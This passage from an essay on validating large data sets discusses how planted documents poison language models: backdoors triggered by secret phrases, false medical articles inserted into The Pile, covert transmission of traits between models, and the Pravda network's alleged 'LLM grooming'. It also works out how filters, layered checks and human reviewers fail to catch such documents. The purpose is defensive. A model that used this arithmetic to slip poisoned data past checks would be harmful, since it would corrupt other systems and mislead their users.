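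The experiment also doesn't show that 250 documents are enough to make a model repeat a false claim as fact. The Czech site Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI* goes further than the experiment did when it describes 250 documents as enough to get information into a model. A false claim about a well-known war may need far more because, unlike a phrase that occurs nowhere else, it has to compete with every genuine document on the subject.

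### False medical information that standard tests missed

A behaviour that appears only after a secret phrase is hard to find by testing a model. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), Alber, Yang and colleagues found that standard tests can also miss false information that any user might encounter. They replaced small parts of The Pile, a popular public collection of training text, with false medical articles. Replacing 0.001% of the tokens made a model produce harmful medical statements more often. In one experiment, according to a passage quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, this meant replacing one million of 100 billion tokens with 2,000 articles about vaccines, and harmful content rose by 4.8%.

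The corrupted models matched the clean ones on the tests that researchers routinely use for medical language models. This is to be expected if the false information concerns a narrow subject. MedQA, one of these tests, has 1,273 questions. If 1% of them were about vaccines and a corrupted model got every one wrong, its score would fall by at most one percentage point, which is less than the test's margin of error of nearly three points. A good score on a broad test is therefore weak evidence that the training data were clean.

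The supplementary information for *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* describes three attempts to repair corrupted models: prompting the model to follow the best evidence and avoid harm, giving it relevant abstracts from the medical database PubMed, and training it further on 16,407 medical questions and answers. None significantly reduced the harmful answers. The models had not been trained to follow instructions, so the first two remedies might work better on a commercial chatbot.

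Checking the model's answers against a knowledge graph worked better. A knowledge graph is a list of facts that each link two concepts, such as a drug and the disease it may treat. GPT-4 broke each answer into statements of this form, and a program looked them up among 416,302 relationships taken from PubMed. The check caught 91.9% of the harmful passages, with 80.3% precision.

But it also raised a lot of false alarms. The supplement gives the check's accuracy as 78.1%, which, together with the other two figures, means that about 715 out of 1,000 test passages must have been harmful, of which the check flagged 657. It must also have flagged about 161 of the 285 harmless ones, a false alarm rate of 56%. If only 5% of passages were harmful, about 8% of the flagged passages would be harmful.

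The graph is probably the main reason for the 56% false alarm rate, because the check treats a true statement as false if the graph doesn't contain it. When a different medical database replaced the graph, the check recognised only about 11% of true relationships. A 56% rate may be acceptable if a flag only sends an answer to a doctor, but if the same check were used to filter training data, it would throw out more than half of the genuine medical text.

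Alber and colleagues divided The Pile's 22 parts according to whether anybody moderates what goes in. Seven parts, including general web pages, public computer code and video subtitles, accept material from almost anyone. Validators can sort the parts this way without reading the documents and use the result to decide where to look first, but the sorting doesn't identify individual false articles.

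### How a filter changes the number needed

Suppose a filter catches a share r of planted documents. If somebody plants n of them, about n(1 − r) get through. For 250 to get through, the number planted has to be

n = 250 / (1 − r)

A filter that catches 99.9% therefore multiplies the number needed by 1,000, from 250 to 250,000. The next table applies this to the invented classifier from the section on classifiers, with one more threshold added, and to the same collection of 260 million documents:

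| Detection rate | False alarm rate | Planted documents needed for 250 to get through | Genuine documents lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | – | 250 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.001% | 625 | 2,600 |
| 90% | 0.01% | 2,500 | 26,000 |
| 99% | 0.1% | 25,000 | 260,000 |
| 99.9% | 1% | 250,000 | 2.6 million |

The calculation assumes that an attack needs 250 documents, although Souly and colleagues' results only place the threshold for the behaviour they tested between 100 and 250. If 100 were enough, the last row would be 100,000. The calculation also assumes that the documents the filter misses are as effective as those it catches.

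The assumption most likely to fail is that the filter catches every kind of planted document equally often. If it catches one kind only half the time, an attacker needs to plant only 500 documents of that kind, however good the filter is on average. The r in the formula should therefore be the detection rate for the kind the filter catches least often, and a validator rarely knows which kind that is. Even for a single known kind, showing that r is at least 99.9% takes about 3,000 test documents, all of them caught.

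If the assumptions do hold, a filter also makes sampling useful again. If 250,000 of 260 million documents are planted, that is about one in a thousand, and a random sample of roughly 3,100 will probably include at least one. If only 250 are planted, the sample would have to be about 3.1 million. This works only if people draw the sample before the filter runs, because afterwards only about 250 planted documents are left.

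For some organisations, 250,000 documents is not a lot. The Pravda network, a group of websites that spread pro-Russian propaganda, published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, an average of more than 250,000 every four weeks. But investigators have identified the websites that published all of these articles, and a developer can block a known website without judging any of its pages.

The developers of TildeOpen, a language model for 34 European languages, removed every page from websites banned in the European Union, including the Pravda network's (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026, *TildeOpen LLM*). They still found propaganda in the remaining Russian text, so they used a program to sort it into 200 topics and deleted the topics with keywords related to geopolitics, history, war or LGBT people. This removed about 5% of the Russian documents. If these documents were of average length,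 they contained around 4 billion tokens.

Bergmanis and colleagues argue that Russian law makes text on these topics unusually one-sided, since publicly opposing the war in Ukraine can lead to 15 years in prison. This is reasonable, but deleting a whole topic also deletes any honest writing about it, including the little that opponents of the war have managed to publish. The developers accept that they may have lost social and cultural nuances. They didn't test the finished model for political bias, so we can't tell how much propaganda the deletion prevented.

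The 2.6 million genuine documents that the table shows as lost are only 1% of the collection, but a classifier's false alarms aren't spread evenly. If most of them are documents in one language or about one disease, the filtered collection may contain hardly any genuine documents of that kind.

### False records in the reference set

Planted records can get past a check, and if they also get into the reference set, they can change the check itself.

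A rule might flag any weight more than three standard deviations above the average. In a reference set with an average of 75 kilograms and a standard deviation of 10, the limit is 105 kilograms. If 5% of the reference records are false and give a weight of 130 kilograms, the average rises to about 78 and the standard deviation to about 15.4, so the limit becomes about 124. The rule will then accept a weight of 120 kilograms, which it would have flagged before.

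Statisticians can reduce this effect by using the median and the spread of the middle half of the values, which a few extreme records hardly change. In the same example, the limit would rise only from 105 to about 108. This protects against a small share of false records, but not when most of the reference set is false.

False records can also distort the measurement of a classifier's error rates. Suppose a classifier has a false alarm rate of 0.1% and a detection rate of 99%, and a validator measures the false alarm rate on 3,000 supposedly genuine records. If all of them are genuine, the classifier will flag about three. If three are false, it will probably flag those as well, and the measured rate will double to 0.2%. The classifier was right about the extra three, but the validator will count them as mistakes and may raise the threshold, which would make the classifier miss more false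 records in the real data.

The remedy is to look at the flagged reference records before counting them as errors, which takes a few minutes when there are six. The origin of a reference record also deserves more effort than that of an ordinary one, because an error there affects how every other record is judged.

In *Effects of Training Data Quality on Classifier Performance*, Karr and Ruane (2026) studied how four kinds of classifier perform as their training data get worse. They trained the classifiers to tell which of three viruses a short piece of DNA came from, using 5,869 pieces, each 101 letters long. They changed each letter in the training set with a probability that they raised in steps from 0 to 95%, retrained the classifiers at each step, and tested them on 6,000 unaltered pieces.

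With the original training data, the four classifiers were right about 74% to 86% of the time. Accuracy fell steadily, at about the same rate for all four, as the probability of changing a letter rose to about 75%. Then all four abruptly began to assign nearly every piece to the same virus. They were right about a third of the time, because a third of the test pieces came from that virus.

Karr and Ruane hadn't expected a sudden collapse, but it may have a simple cause. If a letter of DNA has a 75% chance of changing, and is equally likely to become any of the other three, the result is equally likely to be any of the four letters, and the training data are pure noise. We can therefore infer little from the collapse about a reference set with a few planted records, because the damage here was random and applied to every record.

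As the training data got worse, the four classifiers at first agreed less often. After the collapse they agreed more, because they were all making the same mistake. Classifiers trained on the same bad data may therefore agree most when they are least accurate. Testing them on a few hundred records from an independent source would expose this.

### Planted patterns and natural ones

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) argues that, in general, no method can clean a reference set by searching for records that look planted without assuming something about the genuine data or about the planted records.

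To illustrate the point, the researchers pasted hats onto some of the cat photographs in ImageNet and left the labels unchanged. A classifier trained on the altered data tended to identify other things as cats when someone added a hat to the picture. But a second data set could contain identical pictures and labels because owners really had dressed up their cats. A program that checks only pictures and labels has to return the same result for both data sets, so it must be wrong about one of them.

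A pattern like this can occur even if nobody plants it. In the ordinary version of ImageNet, adding a tennis ball to a picture of something else can make a classifier label it "tennis ball". Other researchers found that antlers similarly made a classifier more likely to label a picture "deer" in a smaller collection.

Methods for finding planted records therefore work only when their assumptions hold. Khaddaj and colleagues sort them by what they assume:

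| Assumption | How the method uses it |
|---|---|
| Planted records look different to the trained model | It searches for outliers in the model's internal representation of the records |
| The planted pattern has a particular form, such as a small size | It searches for patterns of that form |
| Planted records don't help the model with genuine ones | It looks for records that don't improve accuracy on the rest |
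| The important genuine patterns are more common than anything an attacker could plant | It combines models so that a limited number of records can't change the result |

The third assumption resembles the one behind the filter that tested each device's records together. The fourth is false for many real data sets, because some important genuine patterns occur in only a few records.

Khaddaj and colleagues propose a fifth assumption, that the planted pattern is the strongest one in the data. They define strength by training models on many random parts of the data set. Let g(k) be a model's average score on records with the pattern, after training on exactly k other records that have it. The pattern's strength is

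s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

which is how much one more example changes the model. If a tenth picture with a red square raises the score from 0.20 to 0.35, the strength is 0.15. Another picture with some sky in it might add 0.001. Their method flags the records that contain the strongest pattern, and it worked on a range of standard attacks.

There is some reason to assume that the planted pattern is the strongest one. If a genuine pattern were stronger, an attacker could use that instead, and there would be little reason to remove only the planted one. But the researchers point out that an extra picture of a rare dog breed also changes a model a lot. In a collection that nobody has tampered with, the strongest pattern may be a rare breed or a rare disease, and a validator would want to keep those records.

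The argument applies only to what a program can learn from the data set alone. In the example of the cats, a record of who edited the photographs would settle the question. Origin also matters for text written by a language model. Cloud and colleagues found in 2025 that a model could pick up another model's preference for cats by training only on number sequences the other model had written, as Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) recount in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. No check of the content would have caught this. Nief and colleagues found that the effect was fragile and disappeared when they retrained all of the model's parameters, but a record of which model wrote the data is still the only warning a validator would get.

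### More flags than people can read

Planted records can do damage even when a classifier catches them, because somebody has to read what it flags. In the earlier example, a classifier flagged 247 planted documents and 260,000 genuine ones, which would take about 4,340 hours to read. If someone also adds a million clumsy false documents and the classifier flags them all, the reading time rises to about 21,000 hours, or more than ten person-years. If the reviewers have time to read only about 260,000 of the flagged documents and choose them at random, they will see about 51 of the 247 that matter.

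The classifier's precision rises from 0.1% to 79% because most flagged documents are now false. A validator who looks only at precision would think the classifier had improved.

*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) mentions a campaign called Operation Overload, which flooded professional fact-checkers with requests to debunk false claims. The Pravda network's output would also overwhelm anyone who tried to review it. At one minute per article, reading a year's worth would take 30 people working full time for a year.

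Grouping the flagged records before reading any helps here too, because a million clumsy documents probably come from a limited number of sources or repeat the same few texts. The Pravda network, for example, republishes material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers instead of writing its own, according to NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation (Axios, *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds*, 2025). Grouping helps less if the false records come from thousands of unrelated accounts.

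Before the reviewers start on the backlog, somebody should also find out why the number of flags has jumped. The danger is that people will switch the check off, as Meta's engineers did with their noisy alerts.

### Doubt about honest records

The possibility of an attack can reduce the value of a data set even if nobody has tampered with it. Suppose that 1% of the answers in a survey are false, and that a check catches 90% of the false answers and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones. An answer that passes then has about a 0.1% chance of being false. Suppose the validator then learns that false answers may come from AI agents, and that the check catches only 10% of those. If all the false answers come from AI agents, an answer that passes has a 0.95% chance of being false, which is almost the same as before the check, so passing is nearly worthless as evidence that an answer is honest.

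That loss of confidence is rational, but people can also lose more confidence than the evidence justifies. Alyukov and colleagues cite research in which alarm about disinformation lowered trust in the media and made people more sceptical of credible content. They add that the people running Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence, partly to justify their budgets. An exaggerated warning about such a campaign can therefore help it. Anyone who wants to dismiss inconvenient data also gets an excuse, as happened with real footage from Syria.

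A validator can report which kinds of false record the checks would have caught, and how often. This is more helpful than promising that the data set is clean, which wouldn't stop a critic from objecting that false records might exist. Given such a report, the critic has to explain how false records got past the checks.

### The Pravda network and the chatbots

Most of the evidence in this section comes from laboratories. The best-known campaign outside the laboratory is run by the Pravda network, which the French agency VIGINUM exposed in February 2024, when it had more than 190 websites. According to Centrum.cz, the German broadcaster NDR counted over 800,000 articles in three years on the network's German version alone, and 80% of that version's sources were channels on the messaging service Telegram.

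People read very little of what the network publishes. In 2025 the American Sunlight Project concluded that the network might be writing for machines, and called the practice "LLM grooming". *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, an article by the project's researchers in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, describes the aim as getting chatbots to reproduce propaganda, but calls this only a "potential intent". A month after the project's report, NewsGuard published a test in which ten chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of their answers.

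Alyukov and colleagues doubt that the network has corrupted the chatbots. They suggest that chatbots cite it because of data voids, topics that reliable sources hardly cover. A chatbot that searches the web for such a topic may find only the network's articles. They also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions, for using obscure ones, and for counting some answers as repeating a claim when they had described it as disinformation.

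To test their explanation, they gave 13 prompts to four chatbots on 22 April 2025, running each prompt several times and from two countries, and collected 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim. Thirty-four (8%) cited the network, four of them to support a false claim.

All 34 citations came in answers to the ten more specific prompts. These included prompts from NewsGuard's test and some about biological laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia, asking for details that only the network had published. The three prompts about widely debunked claims produced 96 answers and no citations. We'd expect this pattern if data voids were responsible, but it rests on very few prompts. Nearly all the citations came from Microsoft's Copilot, so they may reflect how that chatbot searches the web.

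Three later tests covered similar questions. NDR put 30 queries to chatbots. The British think tank Demos tested five models on claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian organisation under EU and American sanctions that isn't part of the Pravda network. Euronews' *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026) covered the results, and Lasi.lv's *Mākslīgā intelekta čatboti citē Kremļa propagandu* gives the figures. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports the third test, which deliberately used topics with little or no mainstream coverage.

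| Test | Questions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | False claims spread by the Pravda network | 33% of answers repeated the claims |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | Three well-known false claims and ten more specific prompts | 5% of answers supported a false claim, 8% cited the network |
| NDR, 2026 | 30 queries | 2 answers cited the network |
| Demos, July 2026 | 50 claims from one sanctioned organisation | 16.6% of answers used its material in a way that could spread propaganda, 52% rejected the claims |
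| GDI, October 2026 | Topics with little or no mainstream coverage | 70% and 71% of answers from two models repeated contested or false claims |

None of these figures measures how often an ordinary user sees propaganda, because the researchers chose questions likely to produce it. The tests also differed in what they counted. OpenAI objected that Demos had tested a model that was no longer in use and had never been part of the public ChatGPT service. NDR ran only 30 queries, so its result is compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 22%.

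Still, the highest figure comes from the test that looked only at data voids, which supports Alyukov and colleagues' explanation. The flood of articles may still have an effect, because a propaganda site can invent a story that no newspaper has covered and then be the only source on it. Alyukov and colleagues accept that people may create some data voids on purpose, and an article in Lawfare treats data voids and deliberate flooding as two parts of the same problem. The evidence is against the simpler idea that publishing millions of articles is enough to change what chatbots say about well-known events.

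We also can't learn much about training data from these tests. A chatbot that cites a website has usually found it through a search, which it can do without having been trained on any of the network's pages. To measure the effect on training, researchers would have to compare models trained with and without the network's articles, as Souly and colleagues did with their planted documents, but none of the five tests did this.

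When validating a collection, it is useful to check how many genuine records there are on each topic. If 20 propaganda articles are about the course of the war, and the collection has 20,000 other documents on it, they make up 0.1% of the documents on that topic. If the same 20 articles are about a laboratory on which there are only five other documents, they make up 80%. Blocking the network's websites removes the 20 articles in both cases, but a model trained on the remaining documents will have only five about the laboratory to learn from.

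## How far to trust a validation done by machine

After all these checks, the people validating a set of 260 million documents may have read 30,000 of them. Programs assess the rest, and nobody will ever confirm those assessments document by document.

### Relying on evidence one hasn't seen

People were in this position long before they had classifiers. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) gives the example of a physics paper with 99 authors. The physicists had looked at 2.5 million photographs of particle collisions, measured 300,000 events and found 47 of the kind they wanted. No author had examined all the evidence, and some couldn't have judged the parts that others had done.

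Hardwig imagines two people, A and B. A has good reasons to believe a claim. B doesn't know those reasons, and perhaps couldn't understand them, but has good reasons to think that A has them. Hardwig concludes that B can rationally believe the claim too. Otherwise, even the 99 authors would have no right to believe their own result, and the rest of us would have to give up most of what we learn from doctors and mechanics. Almassi (2007), in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, notes that Hardwig could imagine collecting the evidence for some of these beliefs, but that nobody has the time or the intellect to collect it for all of them.

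The argument works only if B has good reasons to rely on A. Sapan Desai's co-authors on the *Lancet* paper had to rely on him for the patient records, which was not irrational in itself. But nobody outside Surgisphere had a good reason to think the records existed, since no outsider had been able to check them.

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a layperson can find reasons to trust an expert. One way is to check the expert's track record. Most people can't follow the calculation that predicts an eclipse, but anyone can see whether the eclipse happens when predicted. A validator can likewise test a classifier by comparing its classifications with facts established later.

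Unlike Hardwig's expert, who can usually explain a judgement to another expert, a classifier produces its score by a calculation that nobody can follow. The philosopher Paul Humphreys calls a process opaque to a person who doesn't know all the steps that bear on whether its result is justified, and essentially opaque if no human being could know them. In a passage that Durán quotes, Humphreys wrote that "no human can examine and justify every element" of such computations. A small text classifier has about 100 million weights, and someone who did one multiplication a second would need about 14 working years to apply each weight once.

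A learned classifier is hard to check because its rule is too large to understand, not just because it processes so many records. Nobody can watch a program apply the rule "flag any weight above 300 kilograms" to 260 million records, but anyone can understand that rule and predict what it will do with the next record.

Koskinen, in *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, argues that relying on a classifier nobody understands strains Hardwig's account of trust among scientists. Scientists trust colleagues who can answer for their work, and they rely on instruments that some colleague understands. Nobody can answer for the results of such a classifier. This is true of individual results, but somebody can still answer for how the classifier was tested. The question is whether a good test result is enough to justify trusting it.

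### Is measured reliability enough?

Humphreys argued in 2004 that scientists couldn't insist on understanding every computation: "We must abandon the insistence on epistemic transparency for computational science" (quoted in the slides *In defense of reliabilist epistemology*). He left open what should replace that requirement.

*Grounds for Trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) argues that trust in computer simulations can rest on their reliability. It draws on reliabilism, a theory of knowledge which holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, even if the believer can't explain how the process works. The paper lists four kinds of evidence that a simulation is reliable: tests against known solutions and measurements, agreement between different models, the record of earlier simulations, and expert judgement. Durán later extended the theory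 to algorithms in general. For a classifier, the corresponding evidence would be its error rates on a reference set, its agreement with other classifiers, its performance on earlier batches, and a specialist's review.

*Can we trust Big Data?* (Symons and Alvarado, 2016) argues that the usual ways of estimating error are hard to apply to software because they suit instruments whose errors change gradually. A thermometer that is right at 10 and 20 degrees, for example, is probably right at 15. Software can work on every input anyone has tried and fail on the next, because it is full of branches, points where a program does one thing or another depending on the input. A program with 100 two-way branches in a row has 2¹⁰⁰ possible paths, or about 10³⁰, and testing a billion of them a second would take roughly 3,000 times the age of the universe. In a 2019 reply to Durán and Formanek, Symons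 and Alvarado argued that trust in a simulation should rest on empirical evidence, good engineering and established theory.

If a validator tests a program on 3,000 records drawn at random from a data set and finds no errors, the program's error rate on that data set is probably below 0.1%, however many paths the program has. This is because the sample will include the paths that records often follow, and paths that no record follows don't affect the error rate.

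A measured error rate holds only for the data from which the validator drew the sample. Armstrong's detector identified the right language model for 98.7% of unaltered passages, but for only 29% of passages that another model had rewritten in the style of company reports. Both figures are correct, so the detector has no single reliability. Philosophers call this the generality problem. The process behind each verdict belongs to many kinds, such as "this detector on any text" and "this detector on rewritten text", and reliabilists need a way to choose the kind whose error rate counts.

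A validator's reliability should be judged on the kind of record most like the one in question. Durán and Formanek are therefore right that a good test result justifies belief even if nobody understands the classifier, provided the data resemble the reference set. Symons and Alvarado are right to be wary when the data don't resemble it.

A validator can test whether the reference records resemble the data set by mixing them with random records from it and training a second program to tell the two apart. If the program does no better than guessing on records it hasn't seen, the two sets are alike in the features it can detect. If it does much better, the error rates measured on the reference records may not apply to the data set. The test won't detect 250 planted documents among 260 million, because the random sample will contain hardly any of them.

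Rare but serious mistakes are another difficulty, which Humphreys himself raised. If the police use a face-recognition program that is nearly always right, a single wrongful identification could still send an innocent person to prison while barely changing the program's accuracy. Durán defends reliabilism against this objection, but it applies strongly to planted data. If 250 documents in a set of 260 million are false, a filter that passes every document is right 99.9999% of the time and catches none of the false ones. A claim of reliability is therefore useful only if it includes the error rate for the harmful kind of mistake.

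### Circular checks

People can easily end up relying on a classifier to measure its own error rates. In 1986 the philosopher William Alston described arguments for the reliability of a source that depend on the source itself. For example, someone might test their eyesight by repeatedly noting, "I seemed to see a tree, and there was a tree", but confirm that the tree was there by looking each time.

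Jonathan Vogel gave a simpler example in 2000. Roxanne has never checked whether her car's fuel gauge works. When it reads "full", she concludes that the tank is full, and so that the gauge was right this time. After doing this many times, she concludes that the gauge is reliable, but her record would be perfect even if the gauge were stuck. Vogel called this kind of reasoning bootstrapping.

Vogel meant the example as an objection to reliabilism. If the gauge happens to work, each of Roxanne's beliefs about the tank comes from a reliable process, so reliabilism seems to count her conclusion as justified too, even though she has never tested the gauge. Durán and Formanek can reply that they require tests against measurements. That is a good reply, but it makes the justification depend on measurements that don't come from the program under test.

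Developers often test a classifier against labels from a language model, which may make many of the same mistakes. Suppose a classifier misses 300 of 1,000 false records. A language model labels the same records and also misses 300, including 250 that the classifier missed, but never labels a genuine record as false. Its labels mark 700 records as false, and the classifier missed only 50 of those. The classifier's measured miss rate is therefore 7%, although its true rate is 30%.

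If the two programs' mistakes were unrelated, they would have about 90 misses in common. The classifier would then have missed 210 of the 700 records labelled false, or 30%, which is the correct miss rate. Labels can therefore be quite inaccurate and still give the right miss rate, as long as their errors are unrelated to the classifier's. In RVL-CDIP the two sets of errors were strongly related, which is why confident learning missed most of the wrong labels.

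Validation is no longer circular when it uses evidence obtained without the classifier. Roxanne could fill a can from the tank or drive until the car stops. A validator can weigh a patient on another scale, telephone a hospital, or use test records whose class is known because the validator made them. A random sample labelled by people also works if they haven't seen the classifier's scores. If paid labellers secretly use a chatbot related to the classifier, the validation becomes circular again, even though people appear to have done the checking.

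Alston thought the problem was much more fundamental, since nobody can show that perception in general is reliable without relying on perception. A validator doesn't have to solve that problem. The clinic's staff can reasonably trust their eyes when they read a second scale, because the fault in the first scale has nothing to do with their eyesight.

### Why a proof checker is different

Mathematicians now accept proofs that no person has read, because a program has checked them. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* admits that using one computer to check another's output sounds circular. But there are good reasons to trust a proof-checking program more than a classifier.

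The program is Lean, a language in which people or AI systems can write proofs in enough detail for a computer to check each step. A small part of Lean, called the kernel, checks the proofs by applying fixed logical rules. It wasn't trained on examples, so its results don't depend on whether a new proof resembles those in a reference set. Experts can also read the kernel's code to look for mistakes.

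In October 2026 the company Axiom Math published a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About 100 mathematicians had written the original proof, in more than 500 articles and roughly 15,000 pages. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), its staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days to produce about 43.1 million lines of Lean. At one line a second, a person would need six working years to read them.

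Mathematicians had accepted the classification much as Hardwig describes. In *Big mathematics*, Remmert and Waldecker treat its history partly as a case of trust and consensus. The number theorist Kevin Buzzard worried about this habit in mathematics generally. In Vice's 2019 article *Number Theorist Fears All Published Math Is Wrong*, he describes mathematicians relying on long proofs they haven't checked because respected "elders" accept them.

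The computer check shows how far mathematicians' trust in the published proof was justified. Axiom found many errors in the published arguments, mostly minor ones such as misprints, mistakes in tables and missing conditions. Another 34 problems, about one for every 440 pages, were more noteworthy. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues describe finding an issue in a published argument for the theorem and using another route. Although the published arguments were less accurate than they looked, the classification itself was correct, and mathematicians had been right to believe it.

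Mistakes by the AI agents would not make the result less certain, because the kernel would have rejected any faulty step. Trust in the 43.1 million lines depends on the kernel and on whether the final statement matches what mathematicians mean by the classification.

Even a program that checks mathematical proofs can be wrong. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, and the kernel of the proof checker Lean accepted it. A malicious program could use a bug to make the kernel accept any statement (Lean, 2026). By their own account, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the developers issued a fix an hour after receiving a report of the bug.

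The false proof had also passed a second checker, nanoda, which another programmer had written separately in a different language. Nanoda didn't have the kernel's bug, but the week-old copy used had an unrelated one, and the proof exploited both. A third checker, lean4lean, did have the kernel's bug, because its developers had based that part on the kernel. A false proof therefore needed two bugs to pass both the kernel and nanoda, but only one to pass both the kernel and lean4lean.

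These additional checkers were used again in November, after Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with the AI model Claude, in about 17 million lines of Lean. *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) reports that several independent checkers accepted the proof. The communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library confirmed that the proved statement is the Riemann hypothesis.

That last step is necessary because a checker can't determine which statement people meant to prove. OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, came with both a paper and a proof in Lean. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Anders Hansen's group at Cambridge found that the two don't correspond. Hansen thinks the Lean version solves the problem, but someone who read only the paper would be wrong to assume that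 the computer had checked its argument.

A proof checker can't answer most questions about a data set, because facts such as a patient's weight in June don't follow from axioms. A few questions can be answered in a similar way, using short, fixed rules that people can inspect, such as comparing hashes, adding up deaths by hospital or looking for repeated identity numbers. Validators can also use such rules to check some of a classifier's verdicts. They can't check a score of 0.97 this way, but if the classifier reports that document A is a copy of document B with a different date, a simple comparison will confirm or refute it, regardless of how the classifier found the pair.

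### Do people correct a wrong verdict?

When a classifier gives a verdict without a reason that people can check, the usual safeguard is a person who can overrule it, but experiments suggest that people often don't do so.

In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues published a test with 27 radiologists, who rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. Each image came with a rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. These are the shares of images that the radiologists rated correctly:

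| Experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the images wrong when the suggestion was wrong.

Training doesn't seem to remove the effect. In 2025 Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave six written cases to 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course on using AI. Half could consult correct advice from a language model, while the other half had advice with deliberate errors in three cases. The first group scored 85% on average and the second 73%. The drop was much smaller than in the mammogram test, partly because half of the second group's advice was still correct.

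In 2025, Jacob Beck and colleagues had 2,784 people review an AI system's suggestions in a data-labelling task. Participants who had to correct every suggestion they marked as wrong were more likely than the others to accept wrong suggestions. Many review programs have the same requirement, which makes rejecting a suggestion slower than accepting it. Participants who were sceptical of AI found more of the errors.

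Other experiments have found that people give machines too little weight. Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues reported in 2023 that radiologists underweighted AI predictions relative to their own judgement, and that access to the predictions didn't always improve diagnosis. The radiologists also treated the predictions as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same scan. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone.

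None of these studies gives a rate that a validator could apply to a document review. Three of them tested doctors, and in two of those the advice was wrong far more often than a good classifier would be. Reviewers get very little practice at disagreeing with a classifier that is right 99 times out of 100, so they may well defer to it more.

The review manager can measure how often reviewers defer to the classifier, which is better than guessing, by attaching wrong verdicts to some records whose class is known and counting how many the reviewers correct. Suppose that a classifier misses 10% of false records, and that reviewers see every record it passes but correct only 20% of its misses. The miss rate falls from 10% to 8%. If the verdict were hidden until the same reviewers had answered, and they recognised 70% of the missed records, the rate would fall to 3% with no extra reading.

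### Layers of checks

Validators often add a second check and multiply the miss rates. Two checks that each miss 10% of false records will together miss 10% × 10% = 1%, but only if they fail independently. The general rule is

share missed by both = (share missed by the first) × (share of those that the second also misses)

If the second check misses every record that the first missed, the answer is 10% and the second check adds nothing. The answer can also be below 1% if the second check happens to be good at the records that are hard for the first.

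Whether two checks miss the same documents can decide whether an attack works. If somebody plants 2,500 documents and each check misses 10% of them, about 25 get past both checks when the misses are independent, but 250 do when the misses are identical. In the poisoning experiments, 250 documents were enough to change a model's behaviour.

More layers help little if all of them have the same blind spot. In this example, each check misses 10% of false records. The last column assumes that half of those misses are records that no check of this type can recognise, and that the rest occur independently:

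| Number of checks | Missed by all, if independent | Missed by all, with a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.01% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 5.001% |

After the second check, further ones achieve almost nothing.

Having different people build the checks doesn't guarantee that the checks will fail independently. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which students at two universities wrote 27 versions of the same program without working together. The researchers ran every version on a million test cases. Individual versions rarely failed, but two or more failed together on 1,255 cases, far more than independent failures would have produced. Some inputs were hard, and different programmers made mistakes on the same ones.

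Language models' errors also overlap. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models in 2025. On one set of test questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company had more errors in common, but the larger and more accurate models made similar mistakes even when they came from different companies. Asking three leading models whether a document is genuine is therefore likely to provide much less evidence than asking three independent judges.

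Goldman describes the extreme case, a follower who agrees with a guru whatever the guru says. The follower's agreement adds no evidence, just as a copy of a report adds none to the original. A reviewer who always accepts the classifier's output also adds no evidence that the output is correct.

Checks are more likely to fail independently if they use different kinds of evidence. Fluent writing may fool both a classifier and a reader, but it doesn't affect a signature, a satellite's position or what hospital staff say by telephone. To measure how much two checks overlap, a validator can run both on the same 300 known false records. If each check misses 30 and they fail independently, both should miss about three of the same records, or 1%. If both miss the same 18, the joint miss rate is 6%.

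If any one check can reject a record, each added check also adds false alarms. Two independent checks that each wrongly flag 2% of genuine records will together flag almost 4%. In a collection of 260 million documents, that is more than 10 million genuine ones, so a second check that mostly repeats the first can do more harm than good.

### Accepting, holding back or rejecting

How much evidence to require depends on what a false record could do. *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* makes this point about computer systems in general: people who use the results can't simply assume they are correct, because an error could have serious moral and legal consequences. A validator can apply it to a data set in five steps:

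1. Write down the intended use and the smallest number of false records that could do harm there.
2. List the evidence that came from neither the supplier nor the classifier.
3. Measure each check's miss rate on records like those in the data set, separately for each kind of false record, and measure how far the checks' misses overlap.
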